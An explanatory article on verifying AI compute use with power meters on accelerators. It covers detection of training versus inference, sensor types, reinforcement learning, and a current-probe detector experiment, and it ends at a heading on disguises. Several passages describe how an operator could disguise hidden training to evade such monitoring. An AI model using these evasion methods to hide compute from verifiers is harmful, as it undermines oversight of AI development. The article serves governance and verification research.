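# Power metering to monitor unmodified AI chips: telling training from inference and estimating computation

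## What is a power meter on an AI chip meant to establish?

Power metering is a proposed method for checking how the owners of AI chips use them. An inspector attaches an electricity meter or a current sensor to the power supply of chips already in use, records how much power they draw over time, and infers what they were doing. The proposal belongs to a young field of research on how governments could verify compliance with AI rules. It relies on the older observation that computers leak information about their work through power draw, heat, radio emissions and noise, which security researchers call side channels.

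The chips are accelerators, processors built for AI computation, such as NVIDIA's H100 and H200 graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. Their two main jobs are training and inference. Training produces a model. The accelerators run examples through a neural network and, after each batch, slightly change its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A large run repeats this step thousands or millions of times over weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a chatbot's users, without changing the weights. The two jobs are similar at the circuit level because both consist mostly of multiplying and adding. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and researchers measure the amount of computation in a job by counting FLOPs.

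### Why rules on AI need a check on chips

Some laws now regulate AI models according to how much computation was used to train them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that the EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and that the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule, set its threshold at 10²⁶. A 2023 US executive order also required reports, for a time, on training runs above 10²⁶ operations. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) puts the speed of an H100 chip at 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, ten H100s could have trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in a year, while a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 3,200 H100s a year at full speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for using such thresholds as a first filter. Models above them should face notification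 requirements and closer testing, and the test results should then inform the choice of safeguards.

A threshold is of little use if the only evidence is the trainer's own word, and demand for better evidence has grown this year. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. In November, Lifland (2026) proposed a first such tool in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, under which each company regularly reports how it divides its computing power and an outside auditor checks the report. Lifland argues that companies can evade nearly every limit on AI research, short of switching the chips off, by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody effectively monitors. Dean and Larsen (2026) worked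 out the scheme in detail in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. In their illustration, research into more capable models takes 66% of a company's computing power without pacing. With pacing, it takes 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. Those percentages start from the company's own logs, so an auditor who doubted the logs would want evidence from another source.

Chips with secure reporting built in could supply that evidence, but nobody has them yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that suitable designs are perhaps three to five years away. Meanwhile, the stock of existing chips keeps growing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. Replacing chips on this scale would be expensive. *Verifying International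 Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, and adds that manufacturers usually cannot repair a security flaw in the hardware once a chip has left the factory.

Current accelerators report their own power and usage through software, but the operator controls the machine that produces the report. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the tamper-resistant circuits and certified firmware needed to trust such reports do not yet exist. A meter on the power cable avoids this problem because its reading never passes through the operator's chips or software, and it requires no change to the chip.

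### Two parties and three questions

Most of this research imagines two parties, an operator and a verifier. The operator, which some papers call the "prover", owns or runs the accelerators and provides a declaration of the work they run. The verifier, which might be a regulator, a rival government or an international agency, checks the operator and does not trust its reports. Shavit describes an operator that may gain by breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, makes the typical assumption that the operator can run any software on the chip but cannot physically touch the verifier's sensor.

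A verifier could hope to learn three things from a power meter. The first is whether the work was training, inference, or something unrelated to AI, such as a climate simulation. The verifier can check this by metering a single chip's supply cable or a whole building, as *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) does with modelled power traces. The second is whether the work matches the declaration, which Kimpson treats as a separate problem with its own kind of detector. The third is the amount of computation. Kimpson and colleagues deliberately set aside the type of work when they estimate this, and ask only how many operations a power reading allows.

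Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Suppose an operator declares an hour of chatbot service on one accelerator, the meter shows a steady 500 watts above the chip's idle level, and the verifier correctly recognises the pattern as inference. The declaration could still be false, because the chip may have run some other model, perhaps to write practice material for a forbidden training run. The amount of computation also remains unknown. If each operation used one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule), the chip performed 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations in the hour. If each used half a picojoule, it performed twice as many, and the trace would be identical. Similarly, a verifier who knew the exact total would still not know whether the computation went into answering users or changing weights. And a trace that fails to match the declaration might mean hidden training or an undeclared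 software update.

The half-picojoule case is physically plausible. Kimpson and colleagues explain that the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values the chip multiplies, where in memory those values sit and the supply voltage. The operator controls all of these, and an outside meter measures only their combined effect.

### From logs on the chip to a meter on the cable

Shavit framed the problem in its current form in 2023, proposing a scheme that uses no power meter. Firmware on each accelerator saves a snapshot of the model's weights at random moments, and the operator keeps a record of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips and test whether the snapshots match the records. Governments also track chip sales so that nobody can build up a secret stock. Shavit estimated that, with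 10 million chips worldwide, inspectors would need to carry out about 232,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a 10²⁵-FLOP training run within 30 days of its end. This would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Shavit acknowledged gaps in the scheme. Many accelerators already on the market lacked the necessary security features and might never get them. There was also no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or running an exempt job, so a fraction of chips would have to stay outside the system until someone found such a method.

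Scher and Thiergart suggested measuring power draw, data traffic and similar quantities with sensors outside the chip, then classifying the work from those measurements. They doubted that this would be enough by itself, because a government could make its training resemble inference by running it, say, 20% slower, and could accept the slowdown. They therefore proposed giving inspectors temporary access to the operator's code. While the inspectors confirm from the code that the chips are running approved inference, they record the power draw as a baseline. Afterwards they monitor only the power draw, and they check the code again if the readings drift or the operator's normal work changes. To cheat, an operator would have to imitate one particular approved job, which is harder than merely not looking like training. Scher and Thiergart did not know how stable such baselines would be over time,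 and they warned that inspectors might struggle to be sure they were reading the real code.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside the chips, taps on network traffic, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The power meter should help to show that a data centre the verifier already knows about is not running large undeclared work, meaning work that uses thousands of high-end chips over several months. Smaller jobs could fall within the margin of error and go undetected. The verifier confirms that the declared work took place mainly through re-execution, which means running parts of it again on hardware the verifier trusts, so the meter does not have to prove this.

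Within that job Baker and colleagues offer three ways of using a meter. The least demanding needs it only to count the hours during which chips were active. The verifier then works out how many hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation here is the share of the chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. Suppose an operator declares a training run of 10²⁴ operations on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the verifier assumes 50% utilisation. The run would account for about 556,000 chip-hours. If the meters recorded 700,000, about 144,000 are unexplained, which at the same utilisation is enough for most of GPT-3's training. The verifier should assume a high utilisation, because otherwise an operator could finish the declared work early and use the remaining hours for undeclared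 work. However, an honest operator with inefficient software may then appear to have done undeclared work.

A more ambitious use is to convert the measured energy into an estimate of total operations and compare it with the declared number. Chips can legitimately perform more operations than declared, because training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recomputes them later. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ operations in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The verifier would therefore allow some excess but cap the ratio of performed to declared operations. The conversion from energy is the weak point, and Baker and colleagues concede that there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation from outside measurements.

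The remaining use compares the detailed shape of the power trace with the shape expected from the declared work, and counts only the matching chip-hours as explained. This is similar to Scher and Thiergart's baseline, except that the verifier may obtain the expected shape by using its own similar hardware. An operator might defeat the check by running the declared job in fewer hours without changing the shape of its power trace. Baker and colleagues leave this possibility for others to test.

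So they want to use the meter to measure how much work was done and check whether it matches the declaration. They treat sorting work into training and inference only as a supplement, because it is too coarse for many rules. For example, if an agreement forbids a company to release a model before it has passed a safety test, the permitted and forbidden activities are both inference.

### How to read a detection rate

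In April 2026, these were still proposals without error rates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported that no published study had measured the false-alarm rate of a power-based training detector, and argued that power readings alone could not distinguish training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling. Most of the direct experiments date from June to November that year, and they rely on two figures that are easy to misread.

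A detector classifies short stretches of recording, called windows. Suppose a researcher tests one on 10,000 windows of five seconds each, of which 1,000 contain training and 9,000 contain only permitted work. If the detector flags 970 of the training windows, its detection rate is 97%. If it also flags 90 of the permitted ones, its false-alarm rate is 1%. An hour holds 720 such windows, so at that rate an accelerator running only permitted work would set off about seven false flags an hour, and a site with 10,000 of them would set off more than 70,000. When training is rare, most flags are false. If only 10 windows in 10,000 contain training, the same detector produces about 10 true flags and 100 false ones, so an inspector who follows them all up will find no training in about ten of every eleven cases.

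Researchers should therefore state whether a false-alarm rate is per window, per hour or per run. They can lower the rate by setting a stricter threshold, which usually lowers the detection rate too, or by ignoring isolated flags. Kimpson, for example, starts an alarm only when the detector flags three of five consecutive windows.

Both rates also depend on which recordings the researchers used to fit the detector. If the 1,000 training windows above came from the same runs as the fitting examples, the 97% might reflect quirks of those runs and predict little about a new one. Careful researchers therefore leave some cases out of the fitting and test the detector on those. Kimpson recorded five ways of disguising training (altering it so that its readings resemble permitted work). He fitted a classifier to examples that left out one disguise, scored it on that disguise, and repeated this for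 each of the five. In the two earlier experiments he reviews, detection stayed high against most disguises but fell against some that were missing from the fitting examples. A real operator would choose its disguise with the detector in mind, so the score on unseen disguises is a better forecast of how the detector would do in practice. Even that score may be too high, because nobody in Kimpson's experiment tuned a disguise against the detector.

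## How does training differ from inference in power draw, and which meters can see it?

A detector can tell training from inference only if the two leave different traces in the supply current. Average power is a poor way to distinguish them. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the power draw of H100 chips during the development of Olmo 3, a family of open language models. In pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, each chip averaged 620 to 649 watts. Chips generating text averaged an estimated 600 watts. In preference tuning, a later training stage in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, chips averaged only 272 to 361 watts. A chip averaging 600 watts could therefore be doing either job, and one averaging 300 could well be training.

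Changes in power draw over time are a better guide. They depend on which part of the hardware is limiting the speed of the work at each moment.

### The phases of a training step

An accelerator does arithmetic, fetches numbers from memory, and exchanges results with other accelerators over a network. The slowest of these limits its speed, and power usually falls while the arithmetic units wait. How long they wait depends on how many operations the chip performs on each number it fetches. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a collection of power traces from 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs, lists the H200's top speed as 989 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format. Its memory delivers 4.8 trillion bytes a second, so a job has to perform about 206 operations on every byte it fetches to keep the arithmetic units fully busy.

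A training step starts with the forward pass, in which the network processes a batch of examples layer by layer to produce predictions. Suppose the batch holds eight texts of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The chip fetches each two-byte weight and uses it for 4,096 multiplications and as many additions, or about 4,096 operations per byte. At that ratio, arithmetic rather than memory access limits the chip's speed, and power draw is high.

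The backward pass then works back through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the error. These results are called gradients. A typical layer needs one large matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so the backward pass takes longer. Wang and colleagues also found that power draw varies more during the backward pass.

The training step ends with the optimiser update, in which the chip uses the gradients to change the weights. The chip performs only a few operations on each number it fetches, so memory access limits its speed and the arithmetic units are mostly idle. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of a single H200 and recorded the current while it ran 17 language models. In their traces, the update is a brief,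 deep dip in current, and most of the signal that remains is at low frequencies. They consider the update the most recognisable part of training, and inference has no counterpart to it.

Their probe filters out changes slower than 34 cycles a second, so it does not show average power. The dip it records is mainly a drop in the strength of rapid fluctuations in the current. An instrument that records only average power might show a much shallower dip at the same moment.

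Training also has patterns that last longer than these phases. Many runs process several small batches before each update, which saves memory. For two models of 13 and 14 billion weights, Gargiulo and Kulp report that two such batches and the update took 1.24 seconds in total. At longer intervals, a run also saves a checkpoint, a copy of its weights on disk. Wang and colleagues found that computation largely pauses during the save and power drops to near the level of an idle chip.

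A large training run adds a phase before each update, when the accelerators combine their gradients over the network. In the simplest arrangement, each accelerator holds a copy of the model and works on different examples, and those that finish early wait for the slowest. The network limits the speed of the exchange, so power draw falls on all the accelerators at the same time.

### The phases of inference

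Inference on a language model has two phases. In prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt at once, which closely resembles the forward pass of training. It uses each weight it fetches for many tokens, so arithmetic limits its speed and power is high. In decode, the chip writes the answer one token at a time and fetches the weights again for each token. If it serves one user, it uses each two-byte weight for one multiplication and one addition. That is one operation per byte, or about 0.5% of the arithmetic units' capacity. Serving 32 users together raises this to about 16%. The true figure is lower because the chip also has to fetch the KV cache, which stores data about the conversation so far. Decode therefore usually lasts longer than prefill and draws less power. In *Minos*, Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded a trace of an 8-billion-weight Llama model on an AMD MI300X. Prefill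 took the first second and decode the next 2.2 seconds.

Power draw can be periodic in inference as well as in training. When a server handles a fixed number of requests that start together and have answers of similar length, they also finish together, and the next group starts with a new burst of prefill. Wang and colleagues call the interval between these bursts the batch-turnover period. With answers of 500 tokens at 50 tokens a second, for example, it would be about ten seconds. Under continuous load, the chip's power does not fall to its idle level during these swings, but it nearly does when a training run saves a checkpoint.

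Real users send requests at irregular times. In the same dataset, sparse or bursty requests left the chips idle between jobs. Power then varied over a range of about 1,100 watts instead of 20, and the steepest changes became about twenty times steeper. Large swings therefore do not prove that a chip is training. A verifier would have to look for regular swings, and even those could come from a bulk inference job.

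### Why the rhythm is faint on one card and strong across a cluster

Repeated training steps make power rise and fall regularly, a pattern called the step rhythm. It can be very hard to see on a single accelerator. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, the simulation study of building meters, also includes readings from one A100 in full use. The rhythm changed the card's draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts, which the paper puts at 0.4% of the board's power. The card was not exchanging gradients with others, so its arithmetic units never had to wait for the network. The chip's own power controller made the rhythm even harder to see by adding an oscillation of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second whenever the load varied.

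Training on many accelerators adds a network pause that occurs on all of them at once. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modeled this pattern from published measurements to study power grid stability. In their model, the cycle repeats about once a second, computation takes up 55 to 80% of each cycle, and power drops by about 30% during the network exchange. They could not validate the model quantitatively against a real facility because such recordings are proprietary.

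*EasyRider* (2026), which proposes hardware to protect the grid from these swings, reports a much larger drop. Large clusters may shed 80 to 95% of their load within a fraction of a second, every few seconds at the end of a training step. The size of the drop depends on how much of the exchange a run can carry out while it is still computing. Morrison and colleagues attribute Olmo 3's high average power in pretraining to good overlap between the two, which allows a rough check. If an H100 drew its rated 700 watts for 70% of each cycle and 30% less for the rest, it would average 637 watts, inside the range they measured. An 80% drop would fit that range only if it lasted no more than about a seventh of the cycle. The 30% figure is therefore plausible for a well-run cluster, though an average cannot show how deep the dips were.

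The other reason for the difference is that synchronised fluctuations add up, while independent ones mostly cancel. If 10,000 accelerators each swing by 200 watts in step, their total power swings by 2 megawatts. If each follows its own timing, the total typically moves by 200 × √10,000 watts, or 20 kilowatts. A synchronised training run is an example of the first case, and separate servers answering separate users are closer to the second. Cancellation also weakens the oscillations caused by the power controllers, because they run independently on each card.

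Electricity companies have already detected training's power cycle from outside the building. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of models of data-centre demand, reports that a year of grid measurements by the American utility Dominion contained a cycle of about 0.4 per second that was first mistaken for a stability problem. Training does not always cycle once a second. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a range from once a second to once every tens of seconds, and *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) adds that faster fluctuations, at 5 to 30 cycles a second, can occur within the high-power part of each cycle.

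Some oscillations at this scale do not come from training. The review of demand models describes one of 14.7 to 14.8 cycles a second that lasted about two hours and came from backup power units. It also reports that another utility, Southern Company, now limits oscillations in a facility's demand to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second. An operator who installs batteries to meet such a limit will also weaken the rhythm at the building's meter, even without intending to hide anything.

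### What each sensor can record

The marks described so far differ in duration by a factor of many thousands. The fastest useful signal on one card changes up to about 20,000 times a second. Gargiulo and Kulp found that almost all of the signal lies below that frequency and the phases of training separate most clearly below 200 Hz. Their inference recordings contain only prefill-style forward passes, so this comparison leaves out decode. They average power over 20 milliseconds to look for the update's dip. The step rhythm repeats about once a second, and checkpoints may be minutes apart. An estimate of total computation needs the energy used over hours or days, and no single sensor covers this whole range well.

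Accelerator boards typically measure their own power with a shunt resistor, which has a small, known resistance and sits in the path of the current. The voltage across it is proportional to the current, and multiplying the current by the supply voltage gives the power. A shunt registers steady current, so it can also measure energy. Adding one requires cutting into the circuit, so on an unmodified card a verifier can use only the manufacturer's shunts and must read them through software that the operator controls.

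Those readings also pass through several stages that blur them. On A100 and H100 boards the sensor samples only part of the time, as Wang and colleagues warn, and one of the standard readings they used is a smoothed average that flattens short peaks. McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes*, tested the sensors of two supercomputers by switching their chips repeatedly between full load and idle. They distinguish the delay before a change appears, the time the reading takes to rise, and the time it takes to fall back. A reading is dependable only within this part of a phase:

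from (start + delay + rise time) to (end − delay − fall time)

If the delay were 50 milliseconds and the rise and fall took 100 milliseconds each, a phase shorter than 300 milliseconds would never give a dependable reading. McDaniel and colleagues avoid some of the smoothing by using the board's running total of energy instead. Some AMD chips update this total every millisecond, and dividing the difference between two readings by the time between them gives the power over that interval. Jain and colleagues used the same method and found the result so noisy that they had to average neighbouring values.

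A verifier who wants a separate sensor can clamp one around the supply cable. One option is a Rogowski probe, a flexible coil in which a changing current induces a voltage. It is fast enough that Gargiulo and Kulp took about 10 million readings a second, and Kimpson about 200,000. But a steady current induces no voltage, so a card drawing a constant 300 watts would produce the same flat line as one drawing a constant 600, and the trace cannot be used to recover total energy. Neither experiment recorded the supply voltage, so both measured changes in current rather than power.

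The missing low frequencies include the step rhythm, since one cycle a second is far below the probe's limit of 34 cycles a second. The rhythm can still appear indirectly if the rapid fluctuations are strong during the forward and backward passes and weak during the update, because their strength then rises and falls once per step. Both experiments therefore compute the signal's strength in two-millisecond frames and look for a repeating pattern in those values.

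Fluctuations faster than half the sampling rate appear in a recording as false slower ones, an effect called aliasing. A filter in front of the recorder can prevent this, but Kimpson's set-up had none. He estimates that aliasing added at most 0.32% to the strength of the signal during training, but that when the chip was idle, the false signal could be up to 13 times as strong as the true one. Very fast sampling is not essential, at least when the operator hides nothing. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their recordings from 9.8 million readings a second to 38,000, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%.

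A Hall-effect probe also clamps around the cable, but it responds to the strength of the magnetic field rather than to changes in it. It can therefore measure steady current and, combined with a voltage reading, energy. Hall-effect probes are usually slower than Rogowski coils, and their zero point drifts with temperature, so small errors can accumulate over weeks. Both direct experiments used Rogowski coils, so they do not show how well a Hall-effect probe would detect training.

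A meter further from the chip covers more equipment in less detail. The two supercomputers have sensors at the server's power input that update every tenth of a second. Their makers found them accurate to within 5% on one machine and 1% on the other. On the second machine, two of the four accelerators share their supply lines with network cards, which add about 30 watts that McDaniel and colleagues had to subtract. A verifier who did not know the wiring would attribute those watts to computation.

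Meters on racks and buildings often report an average over some interval, and this can erase the very rhythm they are supposed to detect. For a rhythm of *f* cycles a second and an averaging time of *τ* seconds, the fraction of the swing that survives is

|sin(π*fτ*) / (π*fτ*)|

If power draw rises and falls once a second, averaging each reading over a tenth of a second preserves 98% of the swing, and averaging over half a second preserves 64%. Averaging over a full second removes the swing entirely, because every reading then covers one complete cycle and comes out the same. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* therefore requires at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A meter too slow to detect the cycle could still measure total energy well.

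| Sensor | Readings per second | Averaging | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shunt on the board, read through software | Tens at most | Smoothing in some readings; gaps on A100 and H100 | The update's dip and other short events |
| Energy counter on some AMD boards | 1,000 | Over the interval between readings | Faster changes; differences between parts of one chip package |
| Rogowski probe on the card's cable | 200,000 to 10 million in the experiments | None | Steady current, and so energy |
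| Hall-effect probe on the card's cable | Depends on the model; usually slower than a Rogowski probe | Usually none | The fastest changes; slow drift causes errors in energy |
| Meter at a server's power input | 10 on the two supercomputers | About a tenth of a second | Short events; which component drew the power |
| Meter on a rack or building | About 10 if chosen for this purpose | Often a second or more on ordinary meters | Activity of single chips; swings that batteries have smoothed |

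### Recognising programs on supercomputers

Kimpson cites three studies of supercomputers, by Copos and Peisert (2020), Köhler and colleagues (2021) and Karimi and colleagues (2024), which show that power traces can identify the programs that users run. All three assumed that the operator had no wish to hide anything. That is reasonable for a computing centre that wants to know how people use its machines, but a verifier's central difficulty is that the operator may try to hide what it runs.

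*Minos* shows how much depends on the choice of features. Jain and colleagues wanted to predict how programs would respond to a limit on the chip's clock speed, so they grouped 18 programs by how often their power draw reached each level. They took each reading above half the chip's rated power, divided it by the rated power, and sorted the results into narrow bands. A program's profile is the share of these readings in each band, and two programs are similar if their profiles have similar proportions.

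The resulting groups do not match the purposes of the programs. *Minos* put language-model inference in a "high-spike" group with simulations of molecules and fluids. It put Llama 2 training in a "mixed" group with protein folding and, at some batch sizes, Llama 2 inference. Its power predictions were still off by only 4% on average. But its profile records how much time a program spends at each power level, not the order in which the levels occur. The update's dip and the step rhythm both depend on that order, so a detector built on such profiles would lose the best evidence of training.

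### Reinforcement learning, where most of the training is inference

The phases above describe training on existing text. In reinforcement learning, which developers now use to teach models to reason, the model writes answers to a set of problems, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes the better answers more likely. The new version of the model then writes the next set. Writing the answers consists of prefill and decode, just as in a chatbot, and takes up much of the time.

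In reinforcement learning, the share of time spent generating answers depends on their length. Gholipour and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed the first 60 steps of a run with a 32-billion-weight model. Generation took 49% of the average step, and 58% when they lengthened the answers to imitate extended reasoning. *NgramRL* (2026) reports a share of over 70% in some cases. In the reasoning version of Olmo 3, answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and generating them took about eight times as long as the training step that followed.

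What a meter records then depends on how the operator lays out the work. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) describes three arrangements. In the first, the same chips take turns at generating and training, so a meter on any of them will eventually record both. In the second, separate pools of chips do the two jobs, and each pool waits for the other. In the third, the pools work at the same time, and the training chips use answers that the generating chips finished earlier. With separate pools, a meter on a generating chip never records a backward pass or an optimiser update, because that chip performs neither.

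Olmo 3 used separate pools of chips for generation and training, working at the same time, and its figures show how classifying chips one by one can mislead. For the larger reasoning model, the generating pool used 68,500 chip-hours and the training pool used 27,400. A perfect detector on every card would therefore have correctly labelled 71% of the chip-hours as inference, even though both pools were helping to train the model. Generation also took 87% of the energy of this model's own post-training, which excludes the base it shared with its sister model. Morrison and colleagues describe the generating work as functionally identical to serving a model to the public at large scale.

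The chips that did change the weights did not stand out either. They drew 130 to 220 watts on average and were idle about 75% of the time while they waited for answers. An idle H100 draws about 100 watts. An inspector who focused on the busiest chips would have missed them, and if the idle time came in long stretches, most five-second windows recorded on them would contain no training.

The timing of training steps also changes. At 50 tokens a second, an answer of 10,000 tokens takes more than three minutes, and one of 32,768, the longest Olmo 3 allowed, takes about eleven. If each update waits for a full set of answers, the main cycle lasts minutes instead of about a second, and its length varies with the answers. A detector tuned to one cycle a second would miss this cycle.

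Chips generating text for reinforcement learning might still be identifiable when they receive new weights. Sharma and colleagues describe a version of the overlapping arrangement in which the chips pause partway through their answers, load the new weights, and recompute the key-value cache for the text so far. A power trace should show a pause and then a burst resembling prefill, repeated after every update and at about the same time across the whole pool. An ordinary chatbot service has no reason to change its weights so often. It is not yet known whether a detector could rely on this pattern, since neither Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings nor Kimpson's include reinforcement learning.

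Ordinary energy saving could weaken such marks. Sharma and colleagues lowered the chips' clock speed separately for generation and training, and in their best case this cut the energy per training token by 28% while slowing the run by less than 1%. In the example they plot, power fell in every phase, but most during training and the scoring of answers that precedes it. An operator trying only to save energy could therefore remove a difference in power between generation and training that a verifier expected to see.

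Some of the inference used to develop a model runs on different machines, and in different weeks, from the training it supports. The Olmo 3 team used 4.9 million chip-hours on Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee, to generate synthetic training data. Morrison and colleagues estimate that this emitted 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the final training runs. For this data generation, a meter in Tennessee could have recorded only inference. An inspector would have had to trace the data to connect that inference with the training in Texas.

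## Can a current probe on one accelerator recognise training, even when it is disguised?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that Gargiulo and Kulp published in September 2026. Their detector takes a five-second recording of the current from one accelerator and labels it as training, inference or non-AI work. When the operator hides nothing, the label is right about 97% of the time, even for language models the detector was not fitted on. When they disguised training in four ways, the detector still caught nearly all of it under three of the disguises, but missed the fourth so often that they added a separate rule to catch it.

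### What they recorded

The accelerator was an H200 NVL, a plug-in card version of the H200, hosted by the company Amodo Design for security research. Gargiulo and Kulp closed their probe around all the positive wires of the card's auxiliary supply. A probe in this position misses the current that the card draws through its slot, as Kimpson notes of his own set-up. In a trial at 100 million readings a second, most of the relevant signal lay below one million cycles a second, so Gargiulo and Kulp made the main recordings at about 10 million readings a second.

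The main dataset has 930 recordings. It covers seventeen open models, from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights to OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 21 billion. For every model there are ten recordings of inference and ten of each of three kinds of training. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. Gradient accumulation processes several small batches before each update. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. For example, a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers, while a typical LoRA addition to it might be two matrices of 4,096 by 16, or about 131,000 numbers in total. The optimiser then has less than 1% as many numbers to change, so the update takes less time.

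That makes 680 recordings of AI work. The other 250 come from 25 non-AI workloads, with ten recordings of each. These include matrix multiplication, sorting, Fourier transforms, copying data within memory and leaving the card idle. Most are single operations that the card repeats, rather than whole programs, so the experiment does not settle the objection in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that a power trace cannot separate training from a climate simulation or a financial model.

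For each model, Gargiulo and Kulp used the same batch size and text length in the inference recordings as in the training recordings, so a detector could not tell them apart just because training jobs are typically larger. They also reloaded the model before every recording, which kept traces of earlier jobs out of the signal.

Other choices made training easier to recognise. Every training recording contains at least one complete optimiser update, and the researchers shortened the accumulation cycle for three models to ensure this. Each workload also ran in a loop for the whole five seconds. In a data centre, jobs start and stop partway through a window, and if a run updated its weights every ten seconds, many windows would not contain an update, which is the most recognisable part of training.

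### From a recording to a label

A recording holds about 49 million readings, and the detector reduces them to 30 numbers, called features. Twenty-two of these describe how the signal is spread over slow and fast fluctuations. Fourteen of the 22 are simply shares. The detector divides the range from 20 Hz to 8 MHz into fourteen bands, measures the signal power *P* in each, and calculates

share of band *i* = *P*ᵢ ÷ (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*₁₄)

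The remaining eight features describe the envelope, which is the signal's strength in two-millisecond frames. They include how much the envelope varies, how often it repeats and what fraction of the time the card is quiet.

None of the 30 depends on the signal's overall strength. If every fluctuation in the current doubled in size, each *P* would rise fourfold and the shares would stay the same. The "quiet" feature is also unaffected, because it counts a frame as quiet when the envelope falls in the bottom fifth of that recording's own range.

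There are two good reasons to discard the overall level. It depends on the model, the batch size and the card's power limit, so a detector that relied on it might learn what a particular model draws instead of what training looks like. An operator can also change it easily. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a similar detector that uses on-board telemetry. It leaves level features out of the part that identifies training, partly to stop an operator from imitating the usage levels of permitted work.

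The 30 features go to a random forest, a standard method built from decision trees. A decision tree assigns a label by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than 30% of the signal lies below 200 Hz. A single tree tends to fit quirks of its examples, so a forest fits many trees, each to a different random selection of the examples, and combines their votes. Gargiulo and Kulp use two forests in sequence. The first decides whether the recording shows AI work and, if it does, the second decides whether that work is training or inference.

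To test the detector on unseen models, Gargiulo and Kulp divided the models into five groups, fitted the forests on four and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until each group had served as the test. All recordings of a model stayed in the same group, so the forests could not succeed by recognising a model from the data they were fitted on. Gargiulo and Kulp ran the whole procedure with four divisions and two random seeds, and averaged the results.

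### What the 97% means

The detector's average accuracy was 96.6%, so it mislabelled about 32 of the 930 recordings. A detector that labelled every recording as training would be right 55% of the time, because 510 of the recordings are of training.

The other headline figure, a macro F1 of 0.955, corrects for that imbalance. F1 combines two quantities for each label. Precision is the share of recordings given the label that deserve it, and recall is the share of recordings deserving the label that receive it:

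F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so the 170 inference recordings count as much as the 510 training ones. The useless detector would score only 0.24.

An inspector would mostly want to know how often permitted inference sets off an alarm, which can't be worked out from either figure. If all 32 errors were inference misclassified as training, the false-alarm rate on inference would be 19% per window and the macro F1 would be 0.955. If half were inference misclassified as non-AI work and half were training misclassified as inference, the false-alarm rate would be zero and the macro F1 would be 0.953. The true mix of errors could lie anywhere between these cases.

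The 97% accuracy figure is also less precise than it looks. Gargiulo and Kulp discarded readings to imitate a slower recorder, which matters mainly because the recording rate affects how much the recordings would expose about the operator's work. Accuracy was 97.0% at half the original rate, fell to 92.1% at 76,000 readings a second, and recovered somewhat at the lowest rate. Discarding readings cannot add information, so some of this variation is probably noise from having only seventeen models.

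Kimpson could not reproduce the original figures from the published recordings. His own processing, which used 25 features and 200,000 readings a second, reached an accuracy of 90.8% and a macro F1 of 0.891. On 300 new recordings that he made to the same design, the macro F1 was 0.933. Both checks support the basic finding, but it seems safer to expect an accuracy in the low to mid 90s than 97% when repeating the work.

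### Four disguises

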